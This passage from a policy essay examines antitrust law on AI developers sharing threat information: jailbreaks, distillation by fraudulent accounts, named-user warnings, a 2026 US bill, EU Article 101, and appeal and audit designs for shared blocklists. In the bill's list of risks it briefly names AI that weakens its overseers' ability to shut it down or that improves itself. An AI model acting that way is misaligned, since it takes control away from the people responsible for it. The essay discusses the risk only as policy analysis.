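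The wording of the label mattered. In 2023 the same court revived the suit over the words "malicious" and "threat", but not over "potentially unwanted program", according to Tushnet's *The fact/opinion divide* (2023). The majority thought a reasonable person would read the first two as a factual claim that the software was malware. In *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*, the law professor Goldman objects that threats lie on a spectrum. He fears that the cost of such lawsuits will make security companies let doubtful software through, especially if its maker can call itself a competitor. Goldman had supported Malwarebytes in court, but the length of the case lends weight to his point about cost. In June 2024, more than seven years after Enigma sued, the trial court was still deciding whether to dismiss the case, and it declined to.

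A false-advertising claim would be harder to bring over a confidential message between AI developers than over a pop-up on a customer's screen, because the message is less like advertising. Malwarebytes argued that its labels weren't commercial advertising, but the trial court didn't dismiss the claim on that ground, as Tushnet (2024) reports in *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?* A flagged company or person might instead sue for defamation or interference with business. Defamation law often protects people who pass on an accusation in good faith to someone with a legitimate interest in it, and the justices in Silver's case pointed the Stock Exchange to this protection.

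A should describe what the accounts did without labeling the people behind them. It can prove from its logs that "these 40 accounts used the same payment card and sent near-identical prompts," but it might have to defend the label "malicious distillation actor" for seven years.

### What the US authorities have said

In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement on sharing information about cyberattacks. They said that antitrust should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing, and that they would judge such sharing under the rule of reason. Threat information is usually technical, such as a malware signature or the address an attack came from. The agencies contrasted it with information about prices, costs and business plans, and saw little danger that companies would use threat information to coordinate prices.

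The statement applies well to jailbreaks and most indicators but badly to the virologist's case, because a judgment about a scientist's intentions isn't technical. The statement also describes only how the agencies approach such cases, so it wouldn't stop a customer from suing.

Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging cyber-threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant research shared between AI developers, but thinks this is uncertain enough to need clearer legislation.

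The Act's definitions limit that argument. A cybersecurity threat has to endanger a computer system or the information on it. A jailbreak plausibly qualifies, because it defeats a security control. A request for help with a biological virus doesn't, because it endangers people rather than computers. Congress also excluded conduct that only violates a consumer service's terms. Distillation through fraudulent accounts could be covered or excluded, depending on whether a court saw it as an attack on the system or only a violation of the terms.

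The Act also expressly does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists. So even where it applies, it protects the sharing of techniques and indicators, but not a shared blocklist.

Another problem is that the Act is temporary. Congress gave it ten years, and it lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November until the end of January 2026, then extended it to 30 September 2026. A company should confirm that Congress has renewed it beyond that date before relying on it for a new exchange. Information shared while the Act was in force stays protected.

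There is also less general guidance than there was. In 2000 the two agencies published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policy and no longer reflected the case law. Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal. The withdrawal didn't change the law or revoke the 2014 statement, but that statement had referred readers to the guidelines for the general analysis.

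The agencies opened an inquiry into possible replacement guidance in February 2026. A month later, Felstead was still urging them to write new guidelines that explicitly protect AI safety research. Until new guidance is issued, developers have to work mainly from the court decisions. They can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it tells a company how it views a specific proposal. This takes effort and requires developers to describe their plans to the people who might prosecute them, but it may well be worth it for an arrangement that will name customers.

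### Article 101 in the European Union

The developers also sell in Europe, where the equivalent rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements between companies, decisions by their associations and "concerted practices" that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Under the second, a prohibited agreement is void. The third allows an exception if the agreement meets four conditions:

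- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- It imposes no restriction that isn't indispensable to the benefit.
- It doesn't let the companies eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

These conditions involve much the same questions as the American rule of reason, but the companies have to prove all four. In an American case, the challenger has to prove harm first and usually has to identify a less restrictive alternative.

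European law also finds collusion more readily when competitors exchange information. A concerted practice can exist without any promise, if companies knowingly replace some of the risk of competition with practical cooperation. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting could be enough. It also presumed that a company that receives sensitive information from a competitor and stays in the market takes that information into account, unless the company proves otherwise.

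This makes shared verdicts riskier in Europe. Suppose A tells B that it has stopped serving a group of biotechnology firms, and B says nothing. An American plaintiff would still have to show that B agreed to do something. A European authority could argue that A had revealed part of its commercial policy and that B must be presumed to have used it. B would want a record showing that it asked only for evidence of misuse and made its own decision from that evidence. Jailbreaks remain the safest thing to share because they don't reveal a developer's commercial policy.

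European courts may be more receptive to arguments about public safety. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice accepted a Dutch rule that stopped lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The rule restricted competition, but the Dutch bar could reasonably think it necessary for the proper practice of law. American engineers had lost with a somewhat similar argument. However, the European court held in *Superleague* (2023), a football case, that this reasoning doesn't apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition. Collective boycotts of competitors are usually such agreements, so a joint ban on a rival would have to meet the four conditions for exemption under Article 101(3).

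The penalties differ as well. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, while private claimants generally recover their losses rather than triple damages. For a company with Google's or Microsoft's revenue, the fine is the larger worry, and it would apply even if the arrangement's servers, staff and paperwork were all in California.

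## Deciding whether AI developers need an antitrust exemption

In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed a law to protect AI developers from antitrust claims when they cooperate against certain dangers. The bill has two main clauses. The sharing clause protects companies that exchange information about threats, and the agreement clause protects companies that agree to delay or limit their models. Critics of an "AI antitrust exemption" are often thinking only of the agreement clause. Even if they are right about it, that isn't a reason to stop one developer from warning another about a jailbreak.

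### What the bill covers

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105) on 23 July, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced its House counterpart (H.R. 9914) the same day. The Senate bill applies to any two or more "non-Federal entities", a term from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 that includes private companies of all kinds. A start-up or a cloud provider could therefore use it, as could the six members of the Frontier Model Forum.

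The cooperation has to concern the potential for at least one of six things to happen:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs, steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health and safety.
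- AI substantially weakens the ability of the people responsible for it to oversee it or shut it down.
- AI improves itself, or helps other AI to improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
- Someone gains unauthorised access to AI, either creating a substantial risk of any of the above or acting for one of the four countries.

The virologist's case fits this list better than it fits the Forum's agreement. The agreement defines threats by unauthorised access, and she did not access anything without authorisation. Under the bill, A would only have to connect her questions to AI's potential to help with a biological weapon, and A could plausibly do that.

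The bill's list leaves out influence operations and ordinary fraud, although fraud is one of the easiest kinds of misuse to justify sharing information about. A company that warned another about the network of fake dating apps would probably get no protection from the bill and would have to rely on the 1925 Cement Manufacturers case.

The list also limits what developers could do to their American rivals. If a start-up in Texas copied Claude to build a cheaper customer service bot, the copying would involve neither a hostile country nor a weapon. Private Chinese companies are a harder case, because a court might ask whether the Chinese government owns, controls or directs them. US agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the copying, but that doesn't mean it directed the companies to do it. The developers could reply that the bill covers the potential for state-directed copying,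 or that the copied skills would help people build weapons.

Companies must also act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk, meaning that only an insubstantial part of what they do may serve another purpose. A company that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. B will have trouble meeting that condition if its product managers can read A's report on what MiniMax is building.

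Exclusive purpose is easy to show for a jailbreak but hard to show for distillation, because the companies are usually protecting both the public and their revenue. In *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies Combat* (2026), published by Senator Jim Banks's office, Banks promises that the bill will help America "maintain our competitive edge". That statement would not help a company accused of protecting its own competitive edge.

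### Exemption or defence

The sponsors describe the bill in three ways. Banks calls it a "safe harbor", a provision that protects conduct meeting stated conditions. Schiff calls it a "statutory exemption" in his press release, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), and a "targeted affirmative defense" in his one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*.

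The summary is the most accurate. The operative clause reads like a full exemption because it states that protected conduct doesn't violate antitrust law, but a later subsection requires companies seeking that protection to prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose.

Suppose a biotechnology firm sues developers A and B for sharing its name. A full exemption might let them get the case dismissed at the start. With an affirmative defence, they would usually have to hand over internal documents about why they acted and then persuade a judge or jury. If they succeed, it no longer matters how much they harmed competition. Placing the burden of proof on the developers is sensible because they know their own motives, while the firm can only guess at them.

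The bill would give developers' lawyers less comfort than its supporters suggest. Their main complaint about current law is that every case depends on its facts, so lawyers can't give engineers a quick answer. But the bill's conditions of good faith, exclusive purpose and reasonable controls also depend on the facts of each case.

### Refusing a customer or a rival

The bill expressly rules out using its sharing clause to permit "boycotting", price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolisation or exchanges of price or cost information. If A and B agreed to refuse the virologist, they couldn't defend the agreement as information-sharing.

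Developer A could still give developer B the user's name and say what it concluded about her, and B could ban her on its own. The bill sets no standard for how strong A's evidence must be, so an honest mistake gets the same protection as an accurate warning. The 2015 Act requires companies to remove personal information that isn't directly related to a threat before sharing information, but the new bill has no such rule. The bill protects companies only from antitrust claims, so she could still sue for defamation.

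The agreement clause is more troubling because it protects agreements to reduce a listed risk by "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, deployment, use or development of AI, and the ban on boycotts doesn't apply to such agreements. The developers could argue that refusing the virologist limits the use of AI in order to reduce the risk of a biological weapon. They would have to notify the Justice Department first and prove their purpose in court.

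A judge might well reject this argument. The clause seems to be about holding back models rather than turning away people, and Schiff's summary lists boycotts among the things that stay illegal. But supporters of the bill also want developers to be able to agree to release a new model only to trusted partners at first, which is an agreement about which customers to serve. If the clause allows developers to exclude everyone outside an approved list, it is hard to see why it would not also allow them to exclude a few named people.

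An agreement to cut off a rival coding start-up such as Windsurf would almost certainly fail, because it would address no listed risk. An agreement to withhold all new models from Moonshot would have a much better chance, since copying by state-directed Chinese entities is the first risk on the list. The main obstacle would be proving that commercial motives played no substantial part.

Congress could fix this by adding one sentence stating that the agreement clause doesn't cover a refusal to serve a named person or company. Developers could still agree on a cautious release, but each would have to choose its trusted partners independently.

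The bill does not require anyone to tell customers that they have been excluded, offer them an appeal or report to the public. Companies that only share information don't have to notify anyone. Those that use the agreement clause must first describe the risk and the proposed restriction to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, but they don't have to wait for an answer before they act.

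The department would have to keep these notices secret, even from freedom of information requests, and could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction. There are good reasons to hide the details of a dangerous capability, but the same rule would hide a notice that named the virologist. The bill doesn't even require the department to publish the number of notices, which probably wouldn't reveal anything sensitive.

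The Attorney General can ask a court to stop cooperation that breaks antitrust law. If the companies have proved their defence, the government must also show that their conduct will probably increase AI security risks overall. Unfairness to customers isn't part of that test, so if developers had a valid defence for shutting out a thousand innocent biologists, the government could stop them only by showing that the exclusion would probably increase those risks.

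### The June amendment and the defence bill

Latta had proposed a similar measure a month earlier. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated 18 June, would have added it to the annual defence policy bill. The measure was headed "Antitrust exemption", but it was also an affirmative defence.

| | Latta's amendment, June 2026 | The bill, July 2026 |
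|---|---|---|
| Who must prove the defence | The companies | The companies |
| What it protects besides threat-sharing | Exchanging information to coordinate a delay or limit | Coordinating or agreeing on a delay or limit |
| Who receives advance notice of a delay or limit | The Attorney General and the FTC | The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division |
| When the protection gives way | Either agency finds bad faith or unreasonably anticompetitive conduct | The companies fail to prove the defence, or the Attorney General shows that the conduct will probably increase AI security risks |
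| Ban on boycotts | Applies only to threat-sharing | Applies only to threat-sharing |
| Notice to excluded customers, appeal, public reporting | None | None |

The amendment protected companies when they exchanged information about a joint delay, but it was unclear whether it protected them when they agreed to one. The bill explicitly protected such agreements. It also removed the FTC's power to end the protection by finding that companies were behaving unreasonably, so an excluded start-up would have one fewer agency to complain to.

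Senators also tried to create an exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that they had secured a narrow one in the defence bill earlier that year. The word "sought" in the headline suggests that it didn't last.

In late August, FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), still showed no action on the House version of the stand-alone bill since its referral to the Judiciary Committee on 23 July. Congress often attaches unrelated measures to its annual defence bill, so a company should check the final text of this year's bill before assuming that it has, or lacks, any protection.

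### The case for an exemption

*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, by Schnabel and Crane in Just Security, makes the fullest case for the bill. They are not neutral, since they developed their own proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which then advised the bill's sponsors.

Supporters of an exemption mainly argue that legal uncertainty delays urgent warnings. An engineer who finds a flaw that probably affects a competitor's model needs to tell the competitor quickly, but the law isn't clear enough for her company's lawyers to let her do so. A formal opinion from the Justice Department or the FTC often takes months, and start-ups, which have fewer lawyers, may not ask for one. Just Security quotes the Institute for Law & AI, which argued in 2024 that without guidance or a safe harbour, "risk-averse in-house legal teams" were unlikely to allow much cooperation between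 ordinary employees.

Schnabel and Crane would welcome new guidance from the agencies but don't think it would be enough, because it can't stop private plaintiffs or claims under state law. They cite cybersecurity, where companies remained uncertain after the agencies' 2014 statement and Congress passed the 2015 Act twenty months later. They concede that the Act may not have changed much about what was legal, and think it helped mainly by making the law clearer.

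Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues instead in Schiff's press release that once companies can share without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". This would be a good reason for the sharing clause even if the companies have exaggerated their fear of the law. It would also be easy to test, since a company that still shared nothing would have to give another reason.

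The arguments for the agreement clause concern problems that sharing can't solve. If three developers have similar new models, a Chinese company can begin copying with access to just one, so a cautious release by the other two achieves little. Similarly, a developer might want to give the government more than the 30 days of testing that a recent executive order requests, but not if its rivals would launch in the meantime.

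The legal need for an exemption is also much clearer for an agreed pause, which is in form an agreement to limit output. Courts usually condemn such agreements automatically, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for breaking them, would also help prove that the companies had an illegal agreement. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop at a specified level of capability, because developers who obey a law aren't conspiring. The companies would then not need to agree on anything, but this is also the least likely solution in the near term.

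### Objections to sharing and objections to slowing down

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, the best-known sceptic, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thinks regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate.

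Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, a week after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for permission to coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* likewise describes Ferguson as objecting to exemptions that would let companies agree on limits to development. His worry is reasonable, because a joint slowdown would benefit companies that are already ahead. But it doesn't apply to a warning about a stolen payment card, because sharing one doesn't protect any company's lead.

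The Trump administration's description of the companies' request as "moat-digging" has the same limitation. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies had asked for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. The administration has been friendlier to narrower cooperation, and in April it promised to help companies coordinate better against distillation.

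In *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies instead. Some of their reasons also apply to sharing blocklists and threat information. One expert noted that industries have often used safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Another thought that Congress might write rules that technology would soon make obsolete, whereas agencies can easily revise or withdraw guidance.

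One panel contributor pointed out that the Supreme Court's decision against the engineers' society may already prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. If so, guidance from the agencies can't make an agreed slowdown lawful, because they can't overrule the Court. Guidance is much better suited to threat-sharing, which existing law mostly seems to allow.

Sharing itself has drawn less criticism. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April that he didn't want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He was expressing a general worry rather than opposing a particular proposal. Gale Slater of American Compass, a conservative think tank, accepts that sharing between rivals can harm competition but thinks the bill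 keeps that risk small. Her statement appears in Banks's press release, so it was likely to be favourable.

### How much cooperation the law has prevented

The obvious objection to the sharing clause is that developers already share threat information without it. The Forum's members signed their agreement in March 2025, three months after the agencies withdrew their general guidance on cooperation between competitors. They have since exchanged information about vulnerabilities and jailbreaks. Anthropic has warned other companies about particular actors. OpenAI has said it needs no waiver, although Just Security lists it among the companies that have suggested for years that antitrust concerns hinder cooperation.

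The law hasn't stopped threat-sharing altogether, but it may have made sharing slower or narrower. The six members needed about a year of legal work before they signed, which a start-up could hardly afford. The Institute for Law & AI's prediction was also about direct contact between ordinary employees, which a formal channel doesn't necessarily provide.

The most specific evidence comes from Meserole, the Forum's director. In testimony that Just Security quotes, he told Congress that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing ways to spot distillation, and had kept them from discussing countermeasures at all. His members would benefit from a change in the law, but he was describing their own conduct. His account is also consistent with Bloomberg's report that three of them were using the Forum to detect copying. Just Security goes too far when it claims that American companies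 aren't working together to stop distillation.

Whether it was a loss that the companies didn't talk depends on what they would have discussed. If A wanted to explain how it recognises a pool of fraudulent accounts, the lawyers were probably too cautious. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested sharing account indicators, network origins, behavioural patterns and hashed prompts, and companies can share all of these without agreeing to refuse anyone. But if the companies wanted to decide together which customers to cut off, their lawyers were right to stop them. Meserole's statement, at least as quoted, doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

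The rest of the evidence is weaker. Schnabel and Crane report that employees of leading developers often blame antitrust lawyers in off-the-record discussions, but they also mention competitive pressure and personal rivalries. Those would discourage cooperation even if the law allowed it, and blaming lawyers is more polite than admitting to not wanting to help a competitor. None of these sources identifies a specific warning that a lawyer blocked, or a harm that resulted. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues that companies can already legally do more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

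The Forum's own records could help settle this. If fear of antitrust law is the main obstacle, members should share information about hacking much more readily than information about viruses, because the 2015 Act covers cyberattacks but not biology. The Forum could also check whether members shared less during the weeks in autumn 2025 when the Act had lapsed. It has published neither comparison.

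On the present evidence, developers don't need an exemption to exchange jailbreaks, indicators or the evidence behind a ban, though they would probably share faster if the rules were clearer. The Justice Department and the FTC could provide much of that clarity by extending their 2014 statement to AI threats, with examples. If private lawsuits still deterred companies from sharing, Congress could pass the sharing clause alone, including its ban on boycotts. In return, it could require companies to, for example, correct mistaken warnings. The agreement clause deserves a separate debate, because companies have a much stronger case for needing it and could do far more damage with it.

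## Designing notice, appeal, oversight and membership

Neither US antitrust law nor the July bill requires AI developers to tell a customer that a rival has warned them about her, or to withdraw a warning that was wrong. Developers who want these protections have to write them into the arrangement. Lenders, card networks and online platforms have run comparable systems for years, with well-documented faults.

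In American credit reporting, lenders tell agencies such as Equifax how customers repay their debts, and the agencies sell the combined records to other lenders. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives consumers rights over those records. Mastercard's MATCH list names businesses whose banks have stopped handling their card payments for reasons such as fraud, and other banks must check the list before accepting a new business. The EU's Digital Services Act sets rules for online services that restrict a user's content or account.

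| | US credit reports | MATCH | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A lender that refuses someone must name the agency that supplied the report | Merchants often find out when another bank refuses them | The service must give the user a statement of reasons |
| Who hears a challenge | The agency, which consults the lender that supplied the information | The bank that made the entry | The platform, then a certified outside body |
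| How long an entry lasts | Seven years for most negative information | Five years | No fixed period, but the statement must give any time limit |
| Main weakness | Agencies tend to accept the lender's word | Only the bank that made the entry can ask for its removal | The outside body's decision doesn't bind the platform |

### What an entry must contain

The simplest entry would be a name and the word "banned". MATCH also requires a bank to choose a reason code, and some codes have thresholds. To list a merchant for excessive chargebacks (payments reversed after a customer disputes them), the bank must find that they exceeded 1% of the merchant's Mastercard sales in one month and came to at least $5,000. Other banks therefore know exactly what the entry means. But Mastercard doesn't check that entries are accurate, and nobody could set such a threshold for users' questions about viruses.

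An AI developer would have to write a short summary instead. It should describe what the user did and when, how the developer linked the account to a named person, and whether the developer investigated the case itself or is repeating someone else's warning. It should also record what the reviewer couldn't establish. In the virologist's case, the reviewer couldn't establish whether she was doing vaccine research, and that is probably the most useful thing Developer A could tell Developer B. Developer A should attach the exchanges that prompted the warning, but not her whole history.

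The arrangement also needs a minimum level of suspicion for naming anyone. A sensible minimum would be evidence of deception, such as false identities or repeated attempts to get round a refusal. If someone asked an alarming question openly, A could share the question without the name. A dangerous person who asked openly would therefore go unnamed, though B could still catch them on its own service.

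The software can enforce part of the evidence rule by rejecting entries that lack evidence. For the child-safety programme Lantern, BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* recommended a system to flag signals that are high-risk or not allowed. The evidence rule isn't working if recipients keep writing back to ask what somebody did, or if hundreds of entries contain the same sentence.

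### Whether recipients must review it themselves

Independent review by the developer receiving a warning reduces wrongful exclusions more than any other safeguard, but a rule that only allows review may achieve little. Banks are allowed to accept a merchant on the MATCH list, yet many automatically refuse anyone listed. AI developers would need a rule that requires review. Software could put an account on hold for a few days while staff look at the warning, but only a person could refuse the customer, and that person would have to record a reason other than the first developer's ban.

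New customers are the hardest to review because B has no record of its own on them. B could open a limited account, which would let the virologist work on her statistics and grant applications but not ask hazardous biology questions until B had reached a decision. This would inconvenience an honest customer much less than a refusal, and would give a dishonest one little help with a weapon.

Members will all claim to review warnings carefully, so someone should test them. The arrangement's staff could send warnings about invented customers, with matching test accounts and deliberately weak evidence. The earlier estimates assumed that a careful reviewer upholds 5% of mistaken verdicts. At that rate, a member would uphold about three of 60 test warnings, so one that upholds 40 isn't reviewing them carefully.

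### When to tell the customer

An American lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied the report and explain that the agency didn't make the decision. The applicant then has 60 days to ask for a free copy, and can dispute anything in it. Employers have to show a job applicant the report before they reject her over it, so that she has a chance to tell them if it describes someone else.

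The Digital Services Act requires a fuller explanation, including the facts behind the decision, the rule involved and any use of automation, but it covers AI services only in part. The duty to give reasons applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. These arguably include chatbots that save conversations and uploaded files. The duties to handle complaints and accept outside dispute bodies apply only to online platforms, which also spread users' information to the public, and most small companies are exempt. A private chatbot conversation doesn't do that, though a public gallery of customised chatbots might. Classifying a chatbot as a search engine, which the Act treats separately, wouldn't trigger any of these duties.

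If the virologist works in Lyon, A probably has to give her reasons for closing her account but may not have to offer her an outside appeal. B probably owes her nothing under the Act if it refuses to open an account, because she has nothing stored there for it to restrict. Yet the shared warning harms her by leading B to refuse. EU data protection law partly fills this gap, since a company that obtains someone's personal data from a third party must normally tell that person within a month. The law makes an exception when telling the person would seriously impair the purpose of collecting the data, and developers would be tempted to use that exception every time.

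They would argue that notice helps attackers. Douek accepts that openness can let bad actors game a system, and a developer that tells someone it is watching his account may well lose the chance to find his accomplices. But once it has banned him, he knows he was caught, and he would learn much more from hearing which trace identified him. B can therefore say in its notice that it relied partly on a warning from A about biology questions asked in March, without mentioning that it matched a payment card.

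Developers can delay notice during an active investigation. American police who search a home secretly must normally tell the owner within 30 days, and need a court's permission to wait longer. Developers could adopt the same period and let an outside reviewer grant extensions. US law is stricter for banks, which may never tell a customer that they have reported him to the authorities for suspicious activity. That rule protects investigations, but it also means an innocent customer can never answer the suspicion, so it would be a poor model for a private arrangement that no court supervises.

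Developers also needn't notify every fraudulent account in a pool of thousands. The Digital Services Act makes a similar exception for deceptive commercial content sent in bulk. The delay rule has failed if it covers most warnings, or if customers regularly learn of a warning only because a third developer has refused them service.

### Who can reverse a mistake

It makes sense for Developer A to hear the first appeal because it has the evidence, but MATCH shows why A shouldn't also hear the final one. A bank can generally have a MATCH entry removed only by reporting that it made the entry in error, although entries about data security can also come off once the merchant complies. A merchant whose bank won't admit a mistake usually has to wait five years for removal.

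Credit agencies have to investigate a dispute, normally within 30 days, and delete anything they can't verify. Both rules would be worth copying for a shared blocklist. But the US consumer finance regulator found in 2012 that the agencies passed about 85% of disputes back to the companies that had supplied the information, generally without forwarding the documents consumers had sent in. Agencies do fix mistakes, but only for people who know enough to complain. A study published by the Federal Trade Commission, also in 2012, found that one consumer in five had an error on at least one report that an agency corrected after a dispute.

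For AI developers, a small outside panel should hear the second appeal, and it should include a biologist for biology cases. The panel should be able to withdraw or correct a warning, but not to order any company to serve or refuse the customer. If it decided whom all the members would serve, their separate choices would become a joint one, which carries antitrust risk. If A lost the appeal, it could still keep the virologist off its own service, but it could no longer tell other companies that she was dangerous.

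A reversal should reach everyone who received the warning, as Douek argues. She adds that a central remedy could help people on small platforms that would never build a proper appeals process. Credit law requires less, since an agency that deletes a mistake has to notify past recipients only if the consumer asks and names them, and for most purposes only if they received a report in the previous six months.

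AI developers could send corrections automatically if the system logged who received each warning and who passed it on. Every recipient would get the correction within a day and have a week to review the customer's case. The system should also keep a record of the withdrawn entry, so that another member can't restore it without new evidence. Credit agencies similarly have to tell a consumer when they restore something they had deleted. To find out whether corrections work, an auditor could pick 50 successful appeals and check how every other member treated those customers afterward.

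### When entries expire

A network address may belong to a different household within weeks, and a stolen payment card is useless to the thief once the bank cancels it. Listing traces like these for 90 days is probably enough. A warning about a named person might last a year, and A could renew it only after reviewing the case again. Seven years, the American limit for most negative credit information, would be far too long for a suspicion based on a few questions. A patient attacker could wait for the warning to expire, but by then he will probably face newer safeguards, and a member can enter him again if he tries the same thing.

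Expiry also has to cover copies. If B saved A's warning in its own system, deleting the shared entry changes nothing for the customer. BSR advised Lantern to set time limits on stored personal data and prevent members from downloading signals in bulk. Developers could likewise look up one applicant at a time and keep only the entries they acted on. The time limits are too long if old entries still produce many matches but hardly any confirmed misuse.

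### Who checks the members

Developers can keep detection methods and suspects' names secret and still show both to an independent auditor who publishes only totals and findings. Douek's account of the Global Network Initiative, which audits technology companies' commitments on free expression and privacy, shows how much such an audit can miss. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed far more collection and sharing of users' data with the US government than the initiative's checks had found, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a founding member, resigned. Douek concludes that overseers need the power to demand information. Auditors of AI threat-sharing would therefore need the power to demand the original logs rather than rely on a member's summary.

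She also wants figures that outsiders can audit and that encourage the right behaviour. Counting new entries rewards members for adding more, whether or not the entries are accurate. It would be better to publish how many people the members named, how often recipients disagreed with the sender, how many appeals succeeded and how long corrections took. All members should have to publish these figures, because openness hurts a company that tries it alone. Twitter was the only platform to release its data on the accounts removed over the Hong Kong protests, and it took most of the criticism for mistakes.

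GIFCT shows how far an existing database can be reformed. It commissioned and paid for BSR's *Human Rights Assessment* (2021), though BSR kept editorial control. The assessment made 47 recommendations, but it covered GIFCT and not its members' own actions. It therefore didn't examine what a platform does after a match, when most wrongful removals would happen.

Replying for GIFCT in *HRIA Response Letter*, Rasmussen (2021) wrote that governments could not add hashes directly to the database and that companies using it had to have an adequate appeals mechanism. GIFCT was still working on remedies. It later worked with START, an American research centre on terrorism, on recommendations to make the database more accurate and transparent. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* says it would carry these out during 2025. In *Updates to Our Human Rights Policy*, GIFCT commits to assessing and tracking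 the database's effects on people's rights.

These are worthwhile changes, but they rely heavily on each member's own appeals process. If a platform restores a video but leaves its hash in the database, the person who posted it may have to appeal again on the next site. GIFCT's advisory committee can't order a correction. An AI arrangement would do better to give its auditor the power to order corrections from the start, since members will be reluctant to add it after an embarrassing case.

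### Who may join

Small developers need shared information most, because they can't afford large teams of investigators. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, argues in its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ’s Request for Comment* (2026) that legal uncertainty falls hardest on small companies. It asks for a safe harbour for sharing information about the misuse of models, but would deny any safe harbour to firms with market power in highly concentrated industries.

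That condition would probably exclude the companies with the most to share. Antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when the squares of the companies' percentage shares add up to more than 1,800. By Menlo's estimates for 2026, the top three companies' shares of business API spending alone give a total of 55² + 31² + 9², or 4,067. Anthropic could still warn a start-up under the ordinary rules, but with no more legal certainty than it has now. It would be more useful to define the safe harbour by what companies share, so that it protected companies of any size when they shared jailbreaks but never covered agreements to refuse customers.

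Each new member also adds a place from which information can leak. A collection of working jailbreaks is valuable to attackers, who might even start a small AI company in order to join. Members could deal with this by offering two levels of access:

- Any developer that passes a basic identity and security check receives attack techniques.
- Only developers with trained reviewers, access logs and a working appeals process can look up named people.

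This would also keep some competent developers out of the exchange of names, which protects wrongly suspected customers but gives small companies less help against known criminals.

GIFCT has written a new confidentiality agreement to support sharing beyond hashes, according to its *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts*. If AI developers signed something similar, a strict version could prevent B from telling the virologist that A had warned about her. The agreement should expressly allow notices, appeals and complaints to regulators.

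A small company may have little say in the rules even as a full member. JustPaste.it relied on larger companies' judgments about what to remove. Douek suggests giving small firms a real part in those judgments and letting them adjust shared tools, as Cloudflare lets its clients do with its software for finding child abuse images. AI developers could reserve board seats for small members and for outsiders with no stake in any member company. They should also give reasons when they reject an applicant, and let it appeal to someone other than its competitors. If small members adopt nearly every warning while large ones reject many, the large ones are in effect deciding for the rest.

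### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon have a joint organisation that could take on some of this work. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body to test the most capable models before release. It would resemble FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American brokerage firms. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called for federal oversight and a board that included independent experts and open-source representatives.

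The plan has since lost its government supervisor. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

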